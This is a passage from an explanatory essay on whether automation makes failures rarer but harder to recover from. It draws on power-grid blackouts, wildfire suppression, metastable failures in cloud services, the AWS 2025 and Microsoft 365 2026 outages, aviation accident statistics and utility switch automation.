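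Real grids offer some circumstantial evidence. *For the Grid and Through the Grid* also cites an analysis by Paul Hines and colleagues, who found that large blackouts in the United States did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite efforts to prevent them. The models would predict this result if utilities used up each improvement, but it would also occur if the improvements were too small.

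*Distribution of blackouts in the power grid (2020)* suggests an economic reason why grids might stay close to the point where a cascade can take down most of the grid. A grid passes that point when each failure causes, on average, more than one further failure. If the average is 0.5, one initial failure leads to an average of two failures in total. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.99 it is 100. Utilities must keep the average below 1 to avoid catastrophe, but every further reduction costs money, so they will probably stop just below 1, where very large blackouts are still possible. This is another example of the law of stretched systems, except that the benefit is lower costs instead of higher output.

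Heavy-tailed blackout sizes are part of the case for this picture, since one would expect them of a grid near such a critical point. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) offers a simpler explanation, which is that city sizes are heavy-tailed too. When a grid breaks apart, the number of people who lose power depends mainly on the largest city in the section that runs short. In American data, the sizes of blackouts and of cities follow very similar curves. Nesti and colleagues also simulated failures on a model of the German grid and found that long chains of small failures were unusual. Nearly 98% of blackouts involved a single break in the network when lines were moderately loaded, and 90% did even when lines were heavily loaded.

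If Nesti and colleagues are right, the heavy tail in blackout sizes is not evidence that grids drift towards a critical point. But their model does not include engineers upgrading lines after a blackout, so it cannot show whether preventing small blackouts is harmful. They also note that extremely long blackouts are much rarer than blackout sizes would suggest, so a blackout that affects 100 times as many people probably does not last 100 times as long. They therefore suspect that spending money on helping customers get through a blackout, for example with local generators and storage, would often do more good than spending it on the network.

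### Margins that stay unused

Whether extra capacity makes a grid safer depends on how its owners use it. Titz, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) simulated the European grid at different stages of the move away from fossil fuels in *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems*. Wind and solar farms are often far from the cities that use their power, so lines carry more electricity over longer distances. The grid also has fewer heavy spinning generators, whose momentum gives operators and automatic systems a little time to react when supply and demand no longer match.

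Grid operators follow a rule that the loss of any one line must not overload another. Titz and colleagues tested what happens when two lines fail at once, in about 1.1 billion cases for each level of emissions. If Europe cut its emissions to 20% of their 1990 level without changing the grid, a double failure would be more likely than today to black out almost the entire continent. Twelve more high-voltage lines would return the risk to roughly today's level, at a cost of about €140 million a year.

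That result holds only if nobody uses the new lines for trade. Titz and colleagues assumed that operators would keep the added capacity in reserve and send power along the same routes as before. If traders filled it instead, electricity would travel even further, and losing a line could leave larger regions short of power. European rules generally favour using all the available capacity, so keeping a permanent reserve would require changing how the market works. The simulation also leaves out much of what happens in the first seconds of a real blackout, and double failures are rare. Even so, it gives a concrete estimate of what a safety margin would cost.

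### Putting out the small fires

Firefighters were preventing small failures long before software did. Foresters recognise a "suppression paradox", in which putting out a fire today leaves more dead wood and undergrowth to burn later. In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) describe another effect, which they call suppression bias. Crews can put out mild fires easily but cannot stop the most intense ones, so the fires that escape are mostly severe.

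Kreider and colleagues separated the two effects by simulating thousands of fires under identical conditions and changing only the firefighting. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 4% of the area burnt with no suppression and 91% with maximum suppression. Suppression also made the fires that did burn more severe, by as much as a century of climate change would have without it.

Despite these figures, suppression reduced the total area burnt. It removed the small fires, so large ones made up more of what remained. The average fire got worse although no individual fire did, as in the factory that automated its routine faults. The bias therefore illustrates the weak reading of the argument about automation. The paradox illustrates the strong reading, because the same spark starts a worse fire when earlier fires have not cleared the ground.

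Suppression does not always leave large fires dominant. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, a simulation of a Mediterranean landscape, found that strong, active firefighting cut the area burnt by up to 89%. It also reduced the share burnt in large fires, which was 82–85% without suppression. An opportunistic strategy cut the total area by only about a tenth. Whether large fires dominate in the two simulations depends heavily on whether the designers assumed that crews could stop some large fires or only mild ones.

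Kreider and colleagues tested a strategy that follows from this. In their "progressive" scenario, crews let more of the mild fires burn and concentrated on the more intense ones they could still control. The share of each fire that burnt severely was about 15% lower than with no firefighting, and the area burnt was spread more evenly among fires than under any other strategy. Designers of automation would find this hard to copy, because they can automate responses only to faults they understand, and those are usually faults people could have repaired easily.

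## Why are large automated services hard to restart?

A large online service such as webmail runs on thousands of servers, and some of them break every day. Users rarely notice, because software sends their requests to working servers, retries those that get no answer and replaces the broken machines. These automatic responses handle small failures well, but when they can't contain a large one, they can keep the service down long after engineers have fixed the original fault.

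### Overloads that outlast their cause

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, call this a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after its original cause is gone. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, illustrate it with a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally gets 700. Interference from another program on the same machines then temporarily reduces the service's capacity to 600.

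Suppose that users' apps wait two seconds for an answer and then resend the request once. During the interference, the service falls behind by 100 requests a second and a queue forms. If the interference stops within ten seconds, the wait never reaches two seconds and the queue clears by itself. If the interference lasts a minute, answers start to arrive after the two-second limit, so every app sends its request twice and the service gets 1,400 requests a second.

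| Stage | New requests per second | Repeated requests per second | Total | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 700 | 0 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Interference begins | 700 | 0 | 700 | 600 |
| Answers arrive too late | 700 | 700 | 1,400 | 600 |
| Interference stops | 700 | 700 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Operators turn some users away | 400 | 400 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Queue has cleared | 400 | 0 | 400 | 1,000 |

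The service stays overloaded after the interference stops, even though it has the same users and capacity as on a normal day. It uses its full capacity to process requests whose senders have already given up. An engineer who looks for the fault may find nothing wrong except the overload.

Each new request counts double during the overload, so the queue shrinks only if new requests fall below 500 a second. If the operators turn away a fifth of the users, the service still gets 1,120 requests a second and the queue keeps growing. Ten minutes after the interference stops, about 280,000 requests are waiting. If the operators now cut new requests to 400 a second, the queue shrinks by 200 a second, and they have to wait more than 20 minutes for it to clear before they can let everybody back in. They could also restart the service and discard the queue, which would lose little because hardly anyone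 is still waiting for those answers.

Huang and colleagues generalise the threshold of 500. A service is safe from this kind of failure if its normal load stays below its capacity divided by the largest factor by which an overload can multiply the work. This threshold is 1,000/2 = 500 if apps repeat each request once. It falls to 1,000/3, or about 333, if they repeat it twice, and no load is safe if they repeat requests without limit.

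Few owners would run a service at less than half its capacity, and Huang and colleagues say that operators knowingly accept the risk of running closer to the limit because it is much more efficient. In their example, a database can answer 300 requests a second. Its owners add a cache, which stores recent answers and handles nine requests in ten, so the service can now take 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, the database gets ten times the requests it can handle. Its answers arrive too late to be stored in the cache, so the cache stays empty and the overload continues. The owners have used the capacity the cache added to take on more traffic, as the law of stretched systems would predict.

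An overload can also sustain itself by reducing capacity, even when no requests are repeated. At Twitter, a long queue of jobs took up memory, so the servers spent more time clearing memory, which slowed the jobs and lengthened the queue. During a test at peak load on a busy day, jobs began to fail, and the success rate kept dropping until engineers turned away enough work.

Huang and colleagues read hundreds of published incident reports to find out how common such failures are. They found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, counting the one at Twitter. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable failures. The failures most often lasted between 4 and 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. Repeated requests sustained over half of the failures. Engineers usually began by undoing whatever had triggered the failure, but this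 was not enough. In more than half of the cases, they had to reduce the load without knowing how far to reduce it.

Companies mostly publish reports on their worst outages, so these durations probably overstate how long a typical metastable failure lasts. The reports were also often vague, and Huang and colleagues marked several cases as only plausible. However, one case supports their threshold. A cluster of database servers that normally ran at 10% to 30% of capacity recovered by itself in about ten minutes once the original cause had gone.

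Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, welcomed the first paper on metastable failures but thought it overstated how new the idea was, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research knew such problems well. It also reminded him of the work of Jens Rasmussen, who co-wrote *Going Solid*, the paper about full hospitals. Since the pattern is old and occurs in hospitals, software is probably only one way to produce it. It is still hard to predict in a particular service. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes these failures as rare and hard to find by testing, and proposes that engineers search for them with mathematical models and simulations first.

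### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer connect to AWS's database service, DynamoDB, in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the automation that manages DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's address book.

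A service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which change constantly as AWS adds machines or existing ones fail. One program, the DNS Planner, writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Another, the DNS Enactor, puts the plans into effect. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one fails.

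Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force. That night, one Enactor was unusually delayed after making this check. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere. The first Enactor then reached the region's main address and, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the new plan with its old one. At the same time, the second Enactor began its routine clean-up and deleted the old plan. Because that plan was now in use, deleting it removed every address from the record.

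Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which program gets to a step first. Normally the next plan would have corrected a bad record, but the deletion left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so people had to repair the record by hand. AWS had installed several Enactors to make the system more reliable, but two of them interfered with each other, which fits Perrow's warning that safety equipment adds new ways for parts to interact.

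| Time since the failure began | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 h 50 min | Engineers identify the DNS record as the source |
| 1 h 27 min | Temporary fixes restore important internal tools |
| 2 h 37 min | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records |
| 4 h 26 min | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the server-lease system |
| 5 h 40 min | The lease system has recovered |
| 9 h 48 min | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
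| 10 h 48 min | New virtual servers start normally |
| 14 h 32 min | The main event ends |
| 28 h 17 min | Operators restore the last data-analysis clusters |

Repairing the DNS records took only 18% of the main event's duration. Most of the remaining twelve hours went to restoring systems that the missing record had disrupted.

The first of these was part of EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A management program holds a lease on each physical server, which records that the program is in charge of that machine. To keep the lease, the program must check in with the machine every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so the leases slowly ran out while DynamoDB was unreachable. Virtual servers that were already running kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

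When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew leases across the whole region. It had so many to renew that the attempts timed out before finishing, and the program put them back in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It also fits the definition of a metastable failure, since the DNS fault was gone but the program was still using its capacity on work it would have to redo.

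AWS had no established recovery procedure for this. Its engineers worked carefully to avoid making things worse, and tried several remedies over an hour and 49 minutes. Then they limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines that ran the program, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back 74 minutes later. Choosing the right action took longer than carrying it out, as one would expect when nobody had prepared for the failure.

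Customers could now start virtual servers again, but many of the servers had no working network connection. The system that sends out network settings had built up its own backlog during the failure and took another five hours to clear it.

The late settings then made the health checks unreliable. AWS's load balancers spread traffic over many machines, and a separate system tests those machines and removes any that seem unhealthy. New machines went into service before their network settings arrived, so a working machine could fail one test and pass the next. The system kept removing machines and putting them back, and this extra work slowed the tests. The delays triggered automatic failover, which directs traffic away from a whole group of data centres, and this took even more working capacity out of service.

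Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought all the healthy machines back and ended the connection errors. They left it off until the afternoon.

Other automation removed machines that AWS could not replace. After health checks failed, it shut down servers behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on demand, while new ones were still hard to start. In Redshift, a data-analysis service, automation began replacing machines when credentials expired. It marked customers' clusters as "modifying", which blocked their queries, and then waited for new machines that did not arrive. Replacing a doubtful machine normally makes sense because a new one is available within minutes, but during the outage it was far better to keep a doubtful machine than to have none.

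AWS's customer support site failed in a similar way. It switched to another region as planned, but a program that supplies account details began to return wrong answers, and the site locked legitimate customers out. AWS had designed the site to bypass that program if it gave no usable response, but had not planned for a response that looked usable and was wrong, so the safeguard was brittle in Woods's sense.

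### Microsoft 365, November 2026

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, lost access to their mailboxes. The outage officially lasted from 16:20 UTC that day to 16:10 UTC the next, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), though its severity varied by place. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reported problems in more than 70 countries. Some British health services cancelled operations, and some staff went back to paper records.

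The defect behind the outage was in a fix that Microsoft had begun rolling out in July to the gateway servers through which users connect to Microsoft 365. Under certain loads, the fix made many tasks wait for the same shared resource, a problem called lock contention. It had caused no trouble for more than three months. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, load tests missed the problem because Microsoft's laboratories mostly used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the contention was worse on newer machines with more cores.

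Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, lists three conditions that together exposed the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the gateways that Exchange Online used, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft states that the combination was within normal limits and would have been harmless without the defect.

Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved about 15 hours earlier. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* explains that a routing fault in the eastern United States had made Teams connections time out, and that an automatic failover then moved the traffic. News reports disagree about whether it moved to a backup gateway or back to the primary one, but the final report establishes that it went towards Exchange Online's gateways, which is what matters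 for the overload.

Reports also differ on why nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. In an early summary, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna blamed "an unrelated issue from the previous day". The final report attributes the reduced capacity to planned maintenance, and IBTimes UK adds that Microsoft was installing the latest version of the service. The later explanation should take precedence, and it makes the outage look more ordinary, because Microsoft takes servers out of service for maintenance all the time.

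With 14% of the servers missing, each of the others carried about 16% more traffic. That was apparently safe until the defect began to freeze servers at the busiest time of day. Software then moved each frozen server's users to working servers, pushing those closer to the load at which they would freeze too. In less than two hours the failure had spread through most of the gateway, and at the worst point more than 80% of its North American servers had stopped responding. If all their users had kept trying, each remaining server would have received five times its normal traffic.

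Rerouting of this kind happens often. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* quotes Lamanna as saying that it "is normally what makes the service resilient". Microsoft had also divided the gateway into thousands of units, with barriers meant to keep a failure inside one part. The barriers failed because of a separate problem that Lamanna did not describe. When North America ran out of working servers, software moved traffic to other regions, which spread the overload to them.

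### Repairing a server that fails again

Microsoft took three hours to establish that it was short of servers rather than facing a surge in traffic, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). The two are hard to tell apart because the load on a working server rises suddenly whether the extra users are new or were redirected from broken servers.

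Restarting the servers did not work. As soon as one came back, waiting users overwhelmed it and it froze again. The company's automated recovery was not built for a failure on this scale.

Its usual ways of undoing a change did not help either. Software companies expect a bad change to cause trouble soon after release, so they keep the previous version ready and put new code behind switches they can turn off. The July change was already months old, and Lamanna wrote that none of these methods could quickly reverse it. Engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier code. They then took each server out of service, restarted it, applied the update, restarted it again and put it back. To get ahead of the waiting users, they did this in large blocks, sometimes more than half a region at once.

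The first servers with the reversed code came back 15 hours into the outage. Microsoft therefore spent about 63% of its outage getting a repair for the original defect into service, whereas AWS had repaired its DNS records 18% of the way through its own outage. AWS's engineers had to correct only records at that stage, not servers, and they finished 1 hour and 47 minutes after finding the source. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) attributes Microsoft's slow recovery to the search for an old defect and the double restarts.

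Whether this was a metastable failure is debatable. The overload sustained itself, continuing through the North American night, long after the peak that helped trigger it. But the restarted servers still contained the defect, so the original cause remained. Microsoft's term, "cascading failure", is the safer description.

Staff memos describe how hard it was to work out what was happening. The Korea Times' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show*, a report based on memos that Reuters had seen, says that engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats, which over 24 hours is about one every eight seconds. Amanda Silver, a vice-president, wrote that they worked through a "fog of war". Diagnostic data was scattered across several tracking systems, and people struggled to maintain a shared understanding of what colleagues suspected and had decided.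 Microsoft's engineers lacked a usable summary because there were more messages than anyone could read. The captain of Air France 447 also lacked one when he came back to the cockpit, because he had heard too little.

The memos also record Lamanna telling a meeting that the component had been through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". His remark recalls the argument about small fires. He may have meant that automation and staff had handled each small failure well enough that nobody rebuilt the component. Without knowing what the failures were, it is hard to say whether any of them warned of this one.

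Microsoft found no business messages permanently lost in the outage, although some messages to long-inactive consumer mailboxes expired. Sending servers keep a message they cannot deliver and try again later, and during the outage Microsoft extended the period for these attempts from 24 to 48 hours. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, so the original period would barely have been enough. Whether repeated attempts prolong an overload depends on the delay between them. An app that tries again after two seconds can keep an overload going, but a mail server that waits much longer adds little to it.

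Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI tools had caused the outage. The outage involved conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote in advance.

### Locked out of the repair

Microsoft's engineers could still talk to one another because Teams chats and meetings had moved off the faulty gateway and worked for most of the outage. Facebook's engineers had more trouble communicating on 4 October 2021, when Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours.

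According to Facebook, a command given during routine maintenance disconnected its data centres from one another. A checking program should have blocked the command, but it had a bug. Facebook had also set up its DNS servers to withdraw from the internet if they could not reach the data centres, so that users would be sent to another location when one had a bad connection. Because every data centre was cut off, all the DNS servers withdrew together.

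Facebook's engineers could not reach the broken equipment remotely because they needed the network to reach it, and the loss of DNS had disabled many of the tools they would have used to investigate. The company had to send people to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. Once the network was back, the engineers restored services gradually because they feared that a sudden return of traffic would cause new crashes and strain the power supply.

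AWS had a milder form of the same problem. Some of its internal tools depended on DynamoDB, so its engineers had to restore those tools before they could continue the recovery. This differs from an operator's loss of skill or knowledge, because an engineer may know exactly what to do and still have no way to do it.

### How much of this did automation cause?

All three outages involved bugs or mistakes that by themselves are weak evidence about automation. Programmers made errors like Microsoft's lock contention long before cloud services existed.

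| Outage | Bug or mistake | What size added | What automation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | A wrong command and a faulty checking program | Too much traffic to restore all at once | Withdrew all the DNS servers together |
| AWS, 2025 | A race between two Enactors | More leases than the system could renew in time | Took working machines out of service |
| Microsoft 365, 2026 | Lock contention in a fix from July | Thousands of units to repair, with users waiting | Moved Teams traffic, then spread the overload |

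The AWS race is a special case because the bug was in the automation. Clerks sharing a list could make the same mistake if one worked from an old copy while another threw old copies away, but a clerk would probably notice that the list was empty. The Enactors had no rule against an empty record and could not repair one.

Size makes a system harder to restart even where little is automated. After a long power cut, fridges and heaters all start at once when the electricity returns, so utilities often reconnect one district at a time. AWS's lease system faced a similar rush, whereas a company with a hundred servers could presumably have renewed its leases before they timed out. But nobody could keep hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date by hand, so without automation AWS's service would be much smaller rather than just slower. Some of the effects attributed to size in the table are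 therefore indirect effects of automation, consistent with the first of the five claims.

The best evidence that automation directly prolonged a failure it was meant to limit comes from AWS's load balancers. The connection errors stopped when engineers switched off the automatic failover, an hour before the network settings that had disrupted the health checks were back to normal. This is close to a before-and-after test, although it happened only once. There is no such test for Microsoft's outage. If its software had not rerouted anyone, users of the first frozen servers would have lost access to their email, and other users might have kept theirs. That would probably have been a smaller outage, but never rerouting users would cause many small outages in an ordinary year.

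The outages give little support to the claim that operators are out of practice. AWS's engineers found the faulty record in 50 minutes, at night, and Microsoft had put top engineers on the problem, according to the memos. Companies might not admit a lack of skill in a public report, but the delays have other good explanations. AWS had no procedure for the collapse of its lease system, Microsoft could not get a clear picture from its own data, and Facebook's tools had failed along with its network. More practice at routine repairs would not have removed any of these obstacles.

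## Do fewer failures make up for harder recoveries?

Software that reroutes users sometimes spreads an outage, but on most days it prevents small ones. A fair assessment of automation has to include the outages it prevents. The strongest evidence for automation comes from airlines, because manufacturers have decades of records on both flights and accidents.

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides passenger and cargo jets into four generations, each more automated than the last. The rates below are ten-year averages, taken from the end of their time in wide use for the first two generations and from the decade to 2025 for the other two.

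| Generation | In service from | What it added | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 (about 1981) |
| Second | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 (about 2008) |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers and terrain warnings | 0.14 (2025) |
| Fourth | 1988 | Computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 (2025) |

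Jets made about 35.2 million flights in 2025. At the rate of the first generation of jets, that would mean about 86 fatal accidents a year. Airbus counted four. Its accident rates exclude one of them, the June crash of a Boeing 787 that killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified the cause.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) compares the last two decades. Fatal accidents per departure fell by 60% and all accidents by 35%, while departures rose by 22%. Accidents have therefore become less likely to be fatal. About 10% of the 306 accidents since 2016 killed someone, compared with 29% of all accidents since 1959. If automation had mainly prevented mild accidents, we would expect the fatal share to have risen. But many of the accidents Boeing lists for 2025 are tail strikes, in which the tail scrapes the runway, or collisions between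 parked and taxiing aircraft. These have little to do with whether a pilot can take over from an autopilot.

### How much of the fall is due to automation?

Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture. Courses that taught crews to work together became standard in the 1980s, as third-generation aircraft were entering service. A comparison between 1981 and 2025 combines the effects of all these changes.

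Comparing the third and fourth generations is fairer, because airlines flew both during the same decade. Fourth-generation aircraft made 59% of the flights in 2025. If third-generation aircraft had made all of them, the rates in the table imply 4.9 fatal accidents a year instead of 2.9. So if technology explains the whole difference, the newer aircraft prevent about two fatal accidents a year. Some of the difference may instead come from the age of the older aircraft, or from which airlines fly them and where. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights.

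The kinds of accident that declined are better evidence. Between the second and third generations, the rate at which crews flew aircraft under control into the ground or water fell by 87%. Navigation displays and terrain warnings are meant to prevent these accidents. Between the third and fourth, fatal losses of control fell by 91%, and the fourth generation's main addition was the kind of protection that Air France 447 lost along with its airspeed readings. Better training alone would probably not have produced such large drops in the accidents that the new systems were meant to prevent. However, accidents in which aircraft left the runway also fell by 60%, and only about 18% of the fleet had Airbus's system for preventing overruns, so something else probably helped reduce those.

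Differences between regions also suggest that aircraft technology is only part of the explanation. *IATA Safety Report 2025* (newmobility.news, 2026) gives figures from the airlines' trade association, which counted one accident for every 759,646 flights worldwide in 2025, or about 1.3 per million. Africa's rate was 7.86 per million, about six times as high. Airports as well as fleets differ between regions, and the association found that poor airport facilities contributed to 16% of accidents.

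Automation therefore probably caused much of the fall in two major kinds of accident, but nobody has measured its share of the overall fall. Some of this automation makes an aircraft's situation more visible to pilots. A terrain warning alerts pilots to a mountain and leaves the flying to them, whereas an autopilot can correct for a failing engine without alerting them.

These rates also don't show how well crews recover, because the number of accidents depends both on how often crews meet trouble and on how often they fail to deal with it. Suppose crews once met serious trouble on 100 flights in a million and failed to recover in 1% of those cases, causing one accident per million flights. If automation cut the trouble to 10 flights in a million but crews now failed in 5% of cases, passengers would still be right to prefer the automated aircraft, because there would be half as many accidents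 even though crews failed to recover from trouble five times as often.

### Repairs that nobody notices

*Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) includes a month of records from Facebook's network in 2018. Software repaired 99.7% of failures in the switches that serve individual racks of computers, but only 75% of failures in the core devices that connect whole data centres, and technicians had to deal with the rest. Automation therefore helped least with the equipment whose failure could affect the most users. People also took longer to fix incidents as Facebook's network grew.

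Software can fix a well-understood fault much faster than people can. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a cloud network in which AI agents repair equipment. It reports that the agents resolved more than 90% of well-understood failures without human help, in minutes instead of hours. In fewer than 5% of cases they acted when no action was needed, and none of those mistakes affected customers. The argument about harder recoveries concerns the failures that were too poorly understood for anyone to automate their repair.

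Public incident reports are much less encouraging, because Nash found that people were needed in 75% of incidents involving automation. She searched the VOID, a collection of these reports, for terms like "automation", "load balancer", "self-heal" and "retry storm", then narrowed the 459 results to the 189 she analysed. She coded each report for whether the automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or been part of the solution. Automation often had more than one role, and sometimes it unexpectedly made things worse.

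Suppose a company's automation encounters 10,000 faults in a year and repairs 9,960 of them without any public report. The other 40 disrupt customers and are reported publicly, and people have to help resolve 30 of them. Someone reading the reports would find that automation needed help in 75% of incidents, although it needed help with only 0.3% of all faults. Facebook's software also left 0.3% of rack-switch failures unrepaired, so Nash's figure is compatible with automation that almost always works.

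Her result is still useful for planning. A company that has a public outage should expect to need people who can resolve it, however well its automation works on other days. But we can't tell from the 75% figure whether automation made those incidents longer.

### The downtime sum

A simple formula combines how often a system fails with how long each failure lasts:

*expected downtime per year = failures per year × average time to recovery*

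A hypothetical booking system run by hand fails 12 times a year for half an hour each time, so its users lose 12 × 0.5 = 6 hours a year. An automated version fails once every two years but takes 10 hours to restore, so its users lose 0.5 × 10 = 5 hours a year on average. The automated version is slightly better, and in most years its users lose nothing.

If users have a backup that lasts four hours, such as a printed list of the day's bookings, the manual system's failures never outlast it. Each failure of the automated system lasts six hours longer than the backup, which leaves users with neither for an average of three hours a year. The choice between the two systems depends on how harm grows with the length of a failure.

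| What users suffer | Manual system, per year | Automated system, per year |
|---|---|---|
| The same harm from every failure, however short | 12 | 0.5 |
| Harm in proportion to the hours lost | 6 | 5 |
| Harm only after the first four hours | 0 | 3 |
| Harm in proportion to the square of the hours | 3 | 50 |

A factory that loses a batch of glass whenever the power flickers is in the top row and should automate. A clinic whose vaccines stay cold for four hours without power is in the third row and should be more cautious about it. If harm is proportional to duration raised to some power, the two systems in this example are equally good at a power of about 1.06, so the manual system is better even if harm rises only a little faster than that. If automation saved more total hours, it could still be the better choice when harm rose much more steeply with duration.

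EPB, a power company in Chattanooga, Tennessee, installed 1,200 automated switches on 171 circuits. When a fault occurs, the switches cut off the damaged section of line and connect the homes beyond it to another substation, usually within two seconds. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ICE Calculator Case Study Overview* (2015) compares the company's outages before and after the change, excluding severe storms.

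| Per customer | 2010 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions a year | 1.42 | 0.69 |
| Average length of an interruption (minutes) | 78.9 | 89.6 |
| Total minutes without power a year | 112 | 61.8 |

The average interruption became 14% longer, but customers spent 45% less time without power. The laboratory explains that automation most easily removes the shorter, milder interruptions. If the remaining ones took as long to repair as before, those that disappeared had lasted about 69 minutes on average. The average could therefore have risen without anyone becoming slower at repairs, as it did in the factory that automated its routine faults.

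The laboratory also used surveys of homes and businesses to estimate what the outages cost customers. That cost fell by 48%, from $55.8 million to $29.0 million a year, so the longer average outage did not cancel out the benefit. The switches cost about $5.6 million a year.

Automation also shortened some of the longest outages. After a storm in July 2012, the switches restored power to about 41,000 customers within five minutes. The laboratory estimated that each would otherwise have waited 16.8 hours, because ten crews would have needed three hours for each of 56 circuits. But that is roughly when the crews would have finished the last circuit. If they had restored the circuits one after another, the average wait would have been nearer ten hours, so the saving was smaller than estimated but still large. EPB's experience doesn't seem unusual. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location,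 Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) covers 266 automatic operations at five utilities, which reduced the number of customers who lost power by up to 45%.

Power lines suit this kind of automation because a switch can isolate a fault before anyone knows its cause. Rerouting power also requires the other substation to have spare capacity, which Microsoft's remaining servers lacked in November 2026.

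### Are outages becoming rarer or longer?

The best recurring survey of data centres comes from the Uptime Institute, a company that advises and certifies them. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) report in *Annual outage analysis 2026* that 74% of operators surveyed in 2020 had suffered an outage with some impact in the previous three years. The figure then fell every year, reaching 50% in 2025, although the improvement was slowing. About one in ten of the operators' worst recent outages was serious or severe, almost the same share as a year earlier.

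This is good evidence that a typical data centre fails less often than it used to. It is weaker evidence about the services that run in them, because software can now move work away from a failed site. Donnellan and colleagues think such software may explain part of the improvement in IT services, but warn that it also adds complexity and can hide new weaknesses.

The evidence about duration is worse. Donnellan and colleagues used news reports and other public sources to compile a list of 122 outages in 2025. Companies resolved 55% of them within 12 hours, but the share lasting more than 48 hours rose for the second year in a row. Because the total also rose slightly, from 119 to 122, the number of long outages on the list must have risen too. It is less certain that long outages increased worldwide, because journalists mostly notice failures that affect the public.

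Even if long outages are increasing, automation may not be the reason. Donnellan and colleagues attribute the change partly to damaged cables, which ships or ground crews have to repair, and to cyberattacks. The British retailer Marks & Spencer stopped online sales for 46 days after criminals encrypted its systems. Outages with these causes provide little evidence about whether operators no longer understand their automation well enough.

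A tracker run by Control Plane, a company that sells cloud software, suggests a much sharper change. According to Financial Express (2026), it counted 62 major outages at four large cloud companies from January 2020 to 10 November 2026. There were about seven a year through 2025, then 18 in just over ten months of 2026. But Control Plane sells protection against outages, so it benefits when they look common, and it may have found recent outages more easily than old ones. Its figures for how long outages lasted also call for caution. It lists a Cloudflare outage in February at 5 hours and 7 minutes, while Cloudflare itself reported 6 hours and 7 minutes. For an AWS outage in May, it counted only the time until most of the service had recovered.

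The tracker lists many physical causes for 2026, including overheating, lightning and drone strikes on AWS sites in the Gulf. Automation can still affect the outcome of such an event. When a London data centre used by Google lost power in October, a faulty controller prevented the emergency generators from taking over when the batteries ran down.

Microsoft's outage soon followed, as did a halt to flights across the United States after a router replacement and trouble at the bank JPMorgan Chase. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) concludes that these were probably separate failures that happened to fall within a few weeks. A rough calculation supports this. Donnellan and colleagues expect 15 to 20 serious or severe public outages in most years. If 18 occur at random times, the chance of four or more in any particular four weeks is about 5%. A year has thirteen such periods, so about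 half of all years should contain at least one such cluster by chance.

Researchers lack the basic data to do better than this. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), a project that publishes failure records from cloud companies and their users, concludes that people understand the reliability of cloud services less well than that of cars. Researchers can use its records to calculate the time between failures and the time to recovery, the two quantities in the downtime formula. To test whether automation makes recovery harder, they would also need to know how automated each service was, what kind of fault it had and how many similar faults its software repaired without anyone noticing.

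Some of this information exists in detailed incident reports that members of the Uptime Institute share with one another under a non-disclosure agreement. Most of those incidents never became outages. Donnellan and colleagues rate these records as more accurate than news reports or their own surveys, but leave the near misses out of their published analysis.

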